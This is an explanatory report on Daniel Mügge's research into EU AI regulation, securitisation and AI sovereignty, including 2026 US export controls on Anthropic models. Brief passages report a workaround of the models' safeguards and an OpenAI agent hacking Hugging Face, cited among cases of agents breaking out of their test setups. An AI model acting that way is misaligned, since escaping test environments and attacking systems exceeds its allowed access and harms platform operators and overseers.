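# Daniel Mügge on EU AI sovereignty and the geopolitics of AI regulation

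## Mügge's path to AI policy and the RegulAite project

Daniel Mügge is a political economist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how the European Union governs artificial intelligence. He leads RegulAite, a five-year research project on EU rules for AI and how rivalry between the larger AI powers shapes them. Much of his work concerns digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, the EU or its citizens to decide for themselves how to build and use digital technology. The EU has made this an explicit goal, but American and Chinese companies design and control most of the operating systems, cloud services and AI platforms that Europeans use, as Mügge pointed out in the University of Amsterdam interview *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025). Since 2023 he has written about the security motives behind technology rules, the meaning of "AI sovereignty", and the EU's newer worry over competitiveness.

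Mügge worked on banks and then on economic statistics for about fifteen years before he turned to AI, and both subjects still influence how he interprets AI policy.

### Banks and the rules they compete under

Mügge first studied the common European market in securities such as shares and bonds. Around 1990, European governments barely agreed on minimal common rules and kept their national systems largely intact. Some ten years later they were opening their markets and harmonising their rules, and in 2001 they adopted the "Lamfalussy process", which shifted power from national governments to the European Commission and a new committee of European regulators. Mügge tried to explain why the governments had changed their position.

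A common explanation for financial liberalisation was globalisation. Capital could move freely, so governments had to liberalise to keep it. In *Reordering the market place*, Mügge (2006) argued that this explained too little, because the timing and content of reforms differed too much between countries, and investment banks, which fiercer competition should have hurt, were making record profits. His own explanation, which he called "competition politics", starts from the structure of the industry. A handful of firms dominate wholesale finance, and they compete only partly on price. Who may enter which market, and on what terms, matters more, and regulation determines that. Firms therefore invest in shaping both the rules and the institutions that write them. When the competitive position of the big firms changes, pressure builds to change both. On this reading, European integration in finance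 mainly served a new "champions league" of large financial firms, and the squeeze on medium-sized firms was not accidental.

Mügge developed the argument in a dissertation that won the 2009 Jean Blondel Prize, a European award in political science, and then in a book, *Widen the Market, Narrow the Competition* (2010). In the book, he drew on policy documents and more than fifty interviews, and concluded that the financial industry's interests had been key to the transfer of regulatory powers to Brussels.

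He later came to doubt part of this picture. In E-International Relations' 2018 *Interview*, he recalled having seen politics as a boxing match between actors who all knew what they wanted. The aftermath of the financial crisis changed his mind. When he and Bart Stellinga, then his PhD student, studied accounting standards in detail, they found that it was often unclear who wanted what, or which rule would help which bank. Mügge still believed that banks lobby against restrictive rules, but he had become more interested in how people form a view of their own interests, which in economic policy they very often do using numbers.

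### Fickle formulas

In 2014 the European Research Council and the Dutch research council NWO each gave Mügge a grant to study those numbers, and in 2016 he became professor of Political Arithmetic. According to the University of Amsterdam (2016), the Englishman William Petty invented "Political Arithmetick" in the 17th century as a way to base policy on statistics.

The project that followed, FickleFormulas, ran until mid-2021. Mügge and his team wanted to know why countries measure their economies the way they do, since the definitions leave much room for choice. Some countries include property prices in inflation, while others don't. In some, a person who works eleven hours a week counts as unemployed, while in others one hour of work makes a person employed. These examples come from *Fickle Formulas*, the project's final report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

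Both the sending and the receiving country record each international trade transaction, and in principle the two records should match. Mügge and his colleague Lukas Linsi found that they often do not. In 2014, the US deficit in goods trade with Mexico was $51 billion in American data and $105 billion in Mexican data. The United States was complaining about the deficit, so if governments had bent the figures to suit themselves, the American figure should have been the larger one. Mügge told E-International Relations that he had begun the project with a strong presumption of manipulation but found very little evidence of it.

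Errors of this size can change what researchers conclude. Linsi and Mügge re-ran a well-known 2004 study by the economist Andrew Rose, who had found, to general surprise, that joining the world trade system did not noticeably increase a country's trade. They got the same result with import records, but when they used export records of the same flows, membership had a strongly positive effect. They concluded that the data were too poor to settle the matter with much confidence, not that Rose was wrong.

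The experts who set the statistical standards knew about the defects and often lamented them. According to the CORDIS report, users expect hard and reliable figures even as the economy becomes harder to measure, so statisticians will not adopt a measure that fits reality better but is less reliable. International comparability slows reform further, because governments have to agree on every revision. Mügge also considered whether powerful interests that profit from the status quo or tunnel vision among statisticians explained the lack of reform, but the evidence supported neither. In *The national accounting paradox* (2021), he and Linsi likewise traced it to the norms of statistical practice itself.

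### What RegulAite set out to study

In 2018 Mügge named technological change as the most intriguing question in his field, but said he had never studied it. In March 2022 NWO awarded him a Vici grant, its large grant for established researchers, worth €1.5 million over five years. The project's official title was "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Global Interdependence". ACES (2022), the university's centre for European studies, reported that the money would let him set up his own research group. Work was to start that September.

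RegulAite's premise was that the EU cannot decide alone how well its AI rules work. In AIhub's *Researching EU regulation around AI* (2022), Mügge gave the example of a Chinese company offering a European hospital a promising system for detecting cancer early. The hospital would want to know whether the developers gathered their training data ethically, but they gathered it in China, beyond the reach of European inspectors. The team would therefore first map how far effective EU regulation depends on what others do. It would then sketch future scenarios for the EU's "AI diplomacy", its dealings with other powers over AI rules, and set out the advantages and drawbacks of each choice.

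He also saw a difficulty in Brussels, where officials need large technology companies' technical knowledge to write rules that work, yet those companies lobby against restrictive rules. He had described a similar situation in finance, where private firms and public officials drew up regulation together in small policy communities.

### The AI Act and its reach beyond Europe

This research centres on the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, negotiated the text with the Commission and reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 and the Council followed in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to apply in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. It permits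 high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for loans, if companies manage the risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It places few or no new obligations on most other uses. A further set of rules, absent from the 2021 proposal, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which have too many uses to fit a single risk class. Their developers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

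In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, Yadav (2025) objected to the EU AI Act's rigid categories and uneven standards for assessing risk. Mügge told the University of Amsterdam in 2025 that the Act mostly protects individual rights and does little about effects on society as a whole, such as AI's role in spreading misinformation.

A company in California has to follow these rules if it sells an AI system in the EU, because the Act applies to anyone who does so, wherever they are based. It also covers some providers abroad whose systems produce results that people use in the EU. A firm that stays out of the European market gives up hundreds of millions of fairly wealthy customers. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, as Europe's ability to influence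 technology rules worldwide through the size of its market. If a firm must meet a strict standard in Europe and finds one product cheaper to make than two, it will apply the European standard everywhere, without any other government having to agree. In the same 2025 interview, Mügge also mentioned a political reason for the EU's strictness, which is that tough rules are easier to impose on foreign companies.

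But binding foreign firms inside Europe does not guarantee that they will change what they do outside it. The article *AI regulation* treats the Brussels effect as one of four possible outcomes of global rule-making, alongside international harmonisation, a patchwork of local regimes and outright fragmentation. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasted the hope that the AI Act would define the global standard with a more modest view, in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other.

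### Regulatory interdependence

Mügge worked out his position shortly before the grant, in an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Regulatory interdependence refers to the effects that one jurisdiction's rules have inside another, and he distinguished three kinds. Incompatible rules can stop products from working together or crossing borders, even when both governments want the same thing. Stricter rules can burden domestic firms that compete with rivals from places with laxer rules. Lax rules abroad can also do harm that trade statistics don't capture, as when authoritarian governments develop tools of oppression that then spread to others.

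How much of this a government can handle alone depends on the use of AI in question. Mügge assessed each regulatory concern by how much foreign cooperation it requires and how much it costs the economy to be stricter than everyone else. Self-driving cars need little cooperation, and strict rules for them cost little, because they drive on European roads, where authorities can check them, and manufacturers can adapt them to local requirements. Rules for the European market do not apply to automated weapons that another country deploys elsewhere. Training data are also hard to regulate, because authorities cannot tell from a finished product how its makers obtained them. He argued that exporting EU rules works well when foreign firms badly want access to the market and authorities can easily monitor compliance. Where Europe has no alternative to a foreign product and too little leverage over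 its maker, it may have to give up some of its regulatory goals.

In the car example, strict European rules cost a company little if it can cheaply build a European version of its product. This makes it easy for the EU to regulate at home, but the company then has little reason to sell that version anywhere else, so the Brussels effect is weaker.

Mügge therefore advised the EU to stop looking for one overall strategy. It could share a standard with the United States for algorithms that score university applications, keep its own rules for those that score loans, and seek global agreements in other areas. Smaller countries have fewer options. In a later handbook chapter, *Regulatory interdependence in AI* (2024), he argued that most jurisdictions end up as "rule takers" in AI, whatever legal authority they formally hold within their borders.

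The 2022 essay treats sovereignty as a quantity to maximise and barely addresses who within Europe would hold it. Mügge made that question the subject of his 2024 article on AI sovereignty. The description of RegulAite has also changed. In 2022 it emphasised making EU rules effective. A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Daniel Mügge*, describes the project as being about how the EU governs AI and how geopolitical and economic competition shapes the politics of it.

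The handbook chapter is one of the project's publications. During the same years, Mügge co-founded the research platform AI & Politics at the university and wrote a short open-access book with Regine Paul and Vali Stan, *The AI Matrix* (2026), on who owns AI, who can pay for it and who has to adjust. His research group at the university also includes the doctoral researcher Leevi Saari. According to the AI Now Institute's *Leevi Saari*, he previously advised on digital legislation, including the AI Act, at the European Parliament.

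### Political choices in technical form

Mügge's work, from early to late, treats seemingly technical matters as political. In his 2006 work, rules on capital reserves, accounting and disclosure decided which banks could compete where. In 2018 he spoke of the "hidden political baggage" in the formulas behind economic figures, because another formula would have favoured other people or other countries. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay he questioned whether the technical committees that write AI standards could really solve regulatory problems "below the radar of explicitly political struggles". When *The AI Matrix* came out, he said in the University of Amsterdam's *AI is about politics* (2026) that people should stop thinking of AI as a meteor that has hit the planet and that everyone must now live with. Governments steer AI through rules, funding and purchases, and they can also refuse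 it.

The meaning of "political" has shifted somewhat across Mügge's work. In his research on banks, it meant that firms pushed for rules that suited them. In his research on statistics, he looked for similar influence and mostly failed to find it. The formulas still produced winners and losers, but usually nobody had designed them to do so. So the fact that an AI rule favours a particular company or country is, on its own, poor evidence that the company or country got it written that way.

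## How security motives enter AI regulation

In 2023 the *Journal of European Public Policy* ran a special issue on what the political scientists Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss called the "regulatory security state". Such a state provides security by making rules for private companies, where states traditionally used their own soldiers, police and intelligence services. Its authority rests more on expertise than on a political mandate. The EU fits this description well. Its member states have hesitated to give it money or troops, but it has written rules for decades, and private companies develop much of the technology that armies and police forces now depend on.

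Kruck and Weiss had shown regulation spreading into security policy. Governments that pursue security through rules for companies come to depend on those companies. Mügge (2023) argued in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* that security was also spreading into regulation, including rules that had mostly served trade, competitiveness or product safety. As this happens, security, a traditional concern of the state, starts to override commercial concerns.

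Security scholars have defined securitization in several competing ways. Mügge said he used the term loosely, for the degree to which people understand something, and perhaps govern it, as a matter of security, whether as a threat, a weak point or a useful tool. Security then takes priority over other considerations, such as individual rights or economic gain. On this view, no technology has a fixed security relevance. Governments can come to see a telecoms network as a danger even if the equipment hasn't changed. Mügge cited the dispute over Huawei's 5G technology as a recent case in which people disagreed about how far to treat a technology as a security matter.

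### From drones to power grids

Mügge placed technologies on a continuum, according to whether people designed them for security and whether anyone actively uses them for it. Armed drones are at one end. Civilian systems that governments co-opt are in the middle. For example, banks use the SWIFT network to send each other payment messages, but governments have also used it to punish Russia and Iran. Energy grids are at the other end. Nobody designed them for security or uses them for it, but an attacker could shut them down, so governments make rules to protect them.

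Mügge thought the special issue had concentrated on technologies like drones. Civilian systems and vulnerable infrastructure matter more for his argument because security concerns enter rules there that also serve other purposes. Digitisation keeps adding to both. Software is also hard to contain, since it can be sent across the world with a click, while an advanced missile requires particular materials and factories. Mügge granted that this is a difference of degree, because advanced software still needs hardware and people who can run it.

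Later research found something similar outside technology regulation. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) covers four EU measures, including the Chips Act and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, and describes how the Commission overcame business opposition by presenting intervention as a way to protect the single market. But formal legal change lagged behind the new language, and funding was short.

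### Why AI is an extreme case

AI has uses along the whole continuum from civilian to military. The same ability to recognise objects can help a car avoid a pedestrian or a drone find a target. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but its two main uses, power and weapons, have stayed the same for decades. AI has far more uses, many of them hard to class as desirable or undesirable, and new ones keep appearing. Mügge worried that governments would follow an "in case of doubt, securitize" logic and treat a very wide range of applications as security matters.

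Officials may also not know what AI could do, so they cannot confidently judge what expertise they need. This problem is unusual, since a government that does not know how to build a satellite navigation system still knows what one is for. Officials' uncertainty about AI gives companies more room to sell them unnecessary products or push for superfluous rules, as long as the security justification is plausible. Officials who adopt a company's description of the problem can end up with such products or rules without having given in to pressure.

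In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had reportedly raised the concern, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had unlocked one hacking-related capability in one instance.

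Mügge considered the developers' knowledge advantage permanent unless governments build matching expertise, which some are now trying to do. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of how long a hacking task a model can complete without human help. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised support for an EU centre for evaluating models in 2027, noting that most of the leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU. If such bodies get good access to new models, the developers' advantage may not be permanent.

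### Two provisions of the AI Act

Mügge took two examples from the draft AI Act, which was still under debate when he wrote.

The first was remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. The draft banned most forms of it but made exceptions for law enforcement, which alarmed privacy advocates and many members of Parliament. In June 2023 Parliament backed a full ban on real-time use, but the December deal kept exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Under the final law, police may use live identification to find victims of crimes such as kidnapping, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

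Each member state chooses whether to allow these exceptions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. In an emergency, police may start before they have authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data, according to the recital that the German firm DATUREX reproduces. The ban has applied since February 2025 and stayed in place when the EU amended the Act in 2026 and added two further prohibitions, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

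Mügge's example therefore held up in a limited form, since a security motive created exceptions to a rule about fundamental rights but did not replace the rule. Critics see more danger in the Act's treatment of police and border authorities. *Cop out*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists uses of AI identified in studies for EU institutions, including assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, although Statewatch knew of no such system in operation. Sander (2026) argued in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions* that the Act frames security threats in ways that end up legitimating harm to people on the move. Both critiques raise the question of whose security a rule protects, which Mügge's definition leaves open.

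His second example was military AI. The Commission, which has few powers in external security, had deliberately left it out of its proposal. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the final Act excludes systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company operates them. Negotiators settled this wording late in the talks. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the exclusion will be hard to apply, because national security is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The official justification, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is partly that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

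Mügge thought the military exclusion had failed, because security concerns entered the debate over civilian AI anyway. But the exclusion is an awkward example of security's growing role in regulation, since it keeps regulation out of a security field. It fits better with the argument in *The security state in Europe* (2023), a reply to Kruck and Weiss in the same special issue, that security by regulation still depends on the power and political authority that only traditional states have. Those states kept their own security work outside the AI Act's rules.

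The later rules on general-purpose models are better evidence for Mügge's argument. Developers of the most advanced models must reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines to include harm to public security. The European Commission counts misuse for cyberattacks among these risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can therefore keep a model out of Europe partly on security grounds, under a law that began with product safety and individual rights.

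### What security does to deals between governments

In his 2022 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Mügge treated regulatory interdependence mostly as a matter of trade and regulatory goals. On that view, two governments have good reason to align their rules if both benefit, even if one benefits more. In the 2023 article, he explained that this changes when governments see the technology as a security matter, because each worries that the other could turn a larger gain against it. Suppose a shared standard would add 2% to Europe's income and 4% to a rival's. Europe should accept it if only absolute gains matter, but it would lose ground to the rival. Mügge expected governments that think this way to share less knowledge and technology, which slows innovation for everyone.

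Mügge also expected cooperation to follow existing alliances, and market size to matter less relative to military power. Russia matters little as a buyer or supplier of digital technology, but its capacity for cyberattacks made it a serious consideration even before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU's influence over foreign rules, by contrast, depends heavily on its market. He thought NATO and other organisations would gain influence over questions the Commission used to handle largely alone.

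Mügge used market access to show how the EU could lose bargaining power abroad. Normally the EU can offer a foreign country's firms easier entry to its market in return for a concession, perhaps in a quite different field. But if it bars that country's cloud providers as a security risk, it can't readmit them in exchange for lower tariffs on European cars unless it is willing to trade away security or admit that the risk was never serious. And if security considerations require it to admit an ally's firms, it can't credibly threaten to exclude them. Mügge noted that the same development strengthens Brussels relative to the member states, because trade and market rules, where the EU has most of its powers, become part of security policy.

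Securitization can also make governments keener on multilateral agreement, for example because they fear an arms race. Mügge made this point only briefly and did not say when it would outweigh the concern with relative gains. The two motives are compatible in principle, because rivals who each want an advantage may still prefer a common limit to an expensive race that neither expects to win, if each can check on the other. In an earlier blog post, *Cooperation á la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation*, Mügge gave the spread of automated weapons as a problem for which the EU depends entirely on other major powers.

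### An American alliance or a separate approach

Mügge described the EU as facing a choice between two courses. American officials had been seeking what he called an "anti-China coalition" on AI since 2021, while the EU hesitated to treat AI as an arms race. The EU could join a US-led alliance, which would mean sharing rules and technology with the United States, restricting their flow to others, and largely giving up its own regulatory model. Or it could keep its "human-centric" approach, distinct from corporate freedom in the United States and state surveillance in China. In 2023 he called the matter undecided.

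In the 2021 blog post, Mügge wrote that the American security framing put Europeans in the "passenger seat", and he advised them to decide issue by issue. He considered the resilience of AI-powered infrastructure a proper subject for NATO, but thought rules for automated loan approval had nothing to do with security. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, made the opposite case in *Injecting Security* (2023). It argued that American and European views on Russia and China were converging and that, because technology was central to their joint security, the two sides should work out their differences over digital rules.

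The order against Anthropic tested these expectations, at a time when Washington was already pressing the EU over its digital rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model, or remote access to one, as an export that needs a licence. The requirement covered every foreign person. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported, while NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the bodies left without access. Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that it could supply the model to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical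 infrastructure.

Mügge's mechanism explains part of this. The US government withheld a technology because it feared what others would do with it, and the size of the European market did not win Europe an exemption. But Mügge had expected cooperation to follow alliances, and even NATO lost access. The Commission's spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). In Mügge's terms, she was trying to move the matter back from security to commerce. The break was temporary, and after talks between Brussels and the White House, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September (Gouin-Peyrot,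 2026, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*).

The EU has not joined an American front against Chinese AI. In October 2026 ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the research centre studies them alongside American and European ones. The centre keeps the models on its own secure machines, and the Commission has no plans to adopt them for everyday tasks. A month later, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers had bought because it was cheap and worked, but then took years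 to remove. The chairmen also found that American firms were already using the models widely.

In 2026 the EU is using the language of security to argue for capabilities of its own, which matches neither of the courses Mügge described. He had equated successful securitization with an EU–US alliance. The separate approach he had in mind in 2023 was about stricter ethical rules, whereas the current one is mainly about having models that nobody else can switch off. In May 2026 Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said of Mythos that Europe needed "equivalent firepower", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. The European Commission wants contingency plans in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access to a model, though it also promises to work with "like-minded partners".

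### How far a real threat settles the rules

Mügge's loose definition makes his thesis hard to disprove, because almost any technology law has some clause about hacking or crime, and he offered no way to measure how much of a law concerns security. A stricter test would be whether a rule would be different without the security motive. The police exceptions and the duties on cyber misuse pass this test, but the AI Act's duties for software that screens job applicants do not, since they serve fairness and individual rights. By this standard, security motives have significantly shaped only some parts of the Act.

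Another objection is that the security framing is correct. In July 2026 the Commission described AI as "a defining element of the threat landscape", because it lets attackers automate their work and operate on a larger scale. That same month an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc mentions this as one of several cases of agents breaking out of their test setups. Officials who regulated such systems only as commercial products would be ignoring a real danger.

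Mügge called the perception that these technologies matter for security "plausible" and cited repeated cyberattacks as support, but he disputed that the technology determines how far security should govern it. Events in the summer of 2026 support his view, because American and European officials responded so differently to the same hacking abilities. The US government first restricted access by nationality. The Commission proposed independent testing before release, criteria for giving European organisations access, and faster repair of software flaws. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

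Mügge's argument does not show which response was better. That depends on how many attacks each measure would prevent and how much it would harm the hospitals, researchers and network operators who would lose a tool they could use to defend themselves.

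## What the EU means by AI sovereignty

*EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024) is about the purpose of European independence in AI. Mügge published it two years before Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models, in a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* on the rhetoric and reality of digital sovereignty. By "AI sovereignty" he meant the EU's ambition to be self-reliant in AI. He argued that the term covers conflicting goals, so anyone who pursues it has to choose between them. In March 2024 he summarised his findings in an essay for a London School of Economics blog.

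### A slogan that suits everyone

The European Commission's slogan for this ambition was "AI made in Europe". In the essay, Mügge argued that it attracted support because it was vague, so people with different hopes for digital technology could each read their own into it. A cloud company can take it as a promise of contracts, and a privacy campaigner as a promise of limits on data collection. Both can support it until the EU has to write a budget or a law, and then one of them may lose. Mügge's argument doesn't depend on whether officials planned the vagueness.

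The word has since spread further. In *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe* (2026), Caffarra complained of "sovereignty overload", with people attaching the term to digital regulation, access to frontier models or whatever else they cared about. Caffarra is an economist who has written since 2024 about a "EuroStack" of European alternatives at each layer of digital technology, so the complaint came from a supporter of sovereignty. *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, observed that people defend digital sovereignty on grounds ranging from competitiveness to "European values", but often don't say how to build those values into the technology.

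### Other powers or large companies

One of Mügge's three trade-offs concerns whom AI sovereignty should guard against. Under what he called jurisdictional sovereignty, the EU seeks independence from other AI powers, chiefly the United States and China, and European authorities and companies are allies. Under citizen sovereignty, citizens gain control over technology, including against large companies, whether or not they are European.

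The case for jurisdictional sovereignty is that a supplier's home government can order it to hand over data or stop serving Europe, and European authorities may be unable to prevent either. In its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission reports that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market and warns that foreign laws on data access may conflict with EU fundamental rights. For example, the EU may be unable to fully enforce the rights of a patient whose records are stored with such a company.

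But European ownership does not in itself give citizens control. A job applicant rejected by an opaque program is no better off because a company in Lyon wrote it. Mügge argued that taking the EU's promise of "human-centric AI" seriously would mean putting citizens first and pushing back against corporate interests. That is harder for a government that treats domestic firms as allies against a rival, because each restriction on them weakens its own side.

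The two goals would conflict over a rule on which customer data companies may use to train AI models. Citizen sovereignty requires that the rule bind European companies too, but jurisdictional sovereignty gives the EU a reason to exempt them, since they need data to catch up.

### Winning the race or leaving it

Mügge also asked whether sovereignty should improve Europe's position in an AI race or let Europe leave it. This report uses "AI race logic" to mean the belief that prosperity or power depends on beating other countries in AI. In Mügge's account, this logic combines the assumptions that future prosperity depends on AI and that the winner takes all. Anyone who accepts both has good reason to try to win the race.

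Much depends on the second assumption, because Europe could prosper from AI without leading in it if latecomers can buy the leaders' models at a fair price. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that the economic value of frontier models' output pulled substantially further ahead of that of merely good models over the preceding year. A Europe that could neither build nor buy the best models would therefore lose more economic value than before, as would a Europe that insisted on using European models that were only good.

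Mügge described the opposite view, in which the main threats to a thriving society are damaging economic dynamics that create inequality, dumb down jobs and harm the environment. In this view, faster AI would not remove these threats and could worsen them, and sovereignty would be valuable because it would let Europe set its own pace and put other problems first. The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) is more sceptical of the term. It treats competitiveness and sovereignty as narrow, poorly defined motives and calls for an industrial policy that challenges concentrated power in the tech industry.

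### Europeans or people elsewhere

The remaining trade-off is between benefit to Europeans and responsibility to people elsewhere. European institutions answer to European voters, whose taxes pay for much of the policy, and Europeans may feel they have little to spare when they are behind in AI. But the EU says it acts on "European values", and Mügge pointed out that these, at least officially, include a commitment to people without an EU passport.

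He gave examples of what that commitment would involve. The EU would take account of AI's environmental footprint abroad, avoid draining poorer countries of AI specialists, foster innovation that benefits poor people there, and restrict the outsourcing of the most degrading work in the AI supply chain. Such a commitment matters for Latin America, which has large reserves of the lithium and rare earths that AI hardware requires but exports them largely unprocessed and buys the finished technology from others. Countries in this position are also likely to be among those Mügge called "rule takers".

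The three trade-offs are logically independent. A government could restrain its own companies and still try to win a race, or leave the race and ignore everyone abroad. So it is informative that, in Mügge's reading, the EU leaned the same way on all three.

### What the Commission wrote from 2018 to 2021

Mügge mapped the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act onto these three dimensions. He names three documents: the 2018 *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2020 White Paper on AI, and *Fostering a European Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 update of the Coordinated Plan.

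Both the plan and the update present "AI made in Europe" as a joint effort by public authorities and European companies. Mügge found hardly any criticism of the corporate motives behind AI development. The White Paper declared that "the race for global leadership" was under way, and the strategy was to spread AI through society faster so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. The Commission acknowledged the environmental impact, such as the use of raw materials and electricity, but showed little interest in slowing or redirecting digitisation to limit it. Mügge also found little concern for the interests of people outside Europe.

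He therefore concluded that EU policy put jurisdictional independence before citizen sovereignty, accepted the logic of an AI race and largely neglected people outside the EU. He added that this approach feeds the geo-economic tensions it responds to. If Europe invests because the United States and China are competing over AI, its investment gives them another reason to continue.

Other documents from the period complicate this reading. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) quotes a 2018 communication in which the Commission wanted the EU to champion AI that "benefits people and society as a whole". The article *Leading the Charge on Digital Regulation* likewise found a lot of text on ethics and human-centricity in the Commission's AI documents. Mügge knew of this language, and his claim still holds if such language did little to set citizens against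 companies. The 2018 passage partly supports him, because it presents concern for people as a way for the EU to stand out and lead globally.

Lucenti (2026), in *Having Your 'Digital' Cake and Eating It*, divided the EU's digital policy differently. In documents and speeches from 2019 to 2024, Lucenti traced a narrative of "digital connectivity", which favours collaboration and open markets, and a newer, defensive one of "digital sovereignty", which favours European industries and less reliance on outsiders. The tension between them is over how open Europe should be to other countries. The conflict Mügge describes, between serving Europe's companies and serving its citizens, would remain even if Europe settled that question, because a closed European market could still serve either.

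### What Parliament tried to add

Strategy papers are imperfect evidence of policy, since officials can set a goal without funding or enforcing it. *Leading the Charge on Digital Regulation* found that two of the Commission's general digital strategies lacked a concrete plan to match objectives with instruments. The AI Act negotiations are better evidence because they produced binding duties.

The European Parliament had proposed amendments that at least mentioned wider concerns, such as environmental damage and help for people who lose out economically from digitalisation. According to Mügge, little of this reached the final Act, and what did was vague and had no force. Negotiators had other wording available and mostly rejected it, which supports his conclusion that the EU's course came from political choices and did not follow naturally from the technology.

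It is weaker evidence about their motives. The AI Act harmonises the conditions for selling AI systems in the EU, and a law of that kind is poorly suited to helping people who lose their jobs. A negotiator could want such help but prefer to pay for it through a social fund.

The Act also complicates Mügge's finding on citizens, because it binds European companies as well as foreign ones to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. His distinction holds if citizen sovereignty requires control as well as protection. A rejected loan applicant may benefit from human oversight of the program that scored her but have no say in whether banks use such programs.

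### Three questions for the 2026 package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package. Two of its parts are proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The others are a strategy for open-source software and a plan for bringing digital technology and AI into the energy sector. Mügge's article predates the package, so the answers given here to his three questions apply his framework but are not his own conclusions.

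The package leans towards jurisdictional sovereignty. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as "Europe's ability to develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The Commission cites a study by its own Joint Research Centre alongside this definition. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the study's definition has four parts, including empowering people through rights and skills. The Commission's definition omits this part, and the four requirements it lists mention individuals only as "end users" who should have more choice.

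Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "protecting our citizens" in the press release *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Parts of the package would also limit the power of any supplier, European or not. Open standards make it cheaper to switch providers, and outsiders can inspect open-source software.

The proposed cloud law sets four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies use. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, found that the proposal restricts foreign actors' use of data generated by a cloud service to train AI. But it does not explicitly extend this restriction to all customer data, or expressly stop providers from training on customer data within the EU. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply. The restriction is still based on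 jurisdiction, since it depends on who trains the model and where. Warso and Irion recommended a ban on training any AI system with such data unless the public body explicitly agrees.

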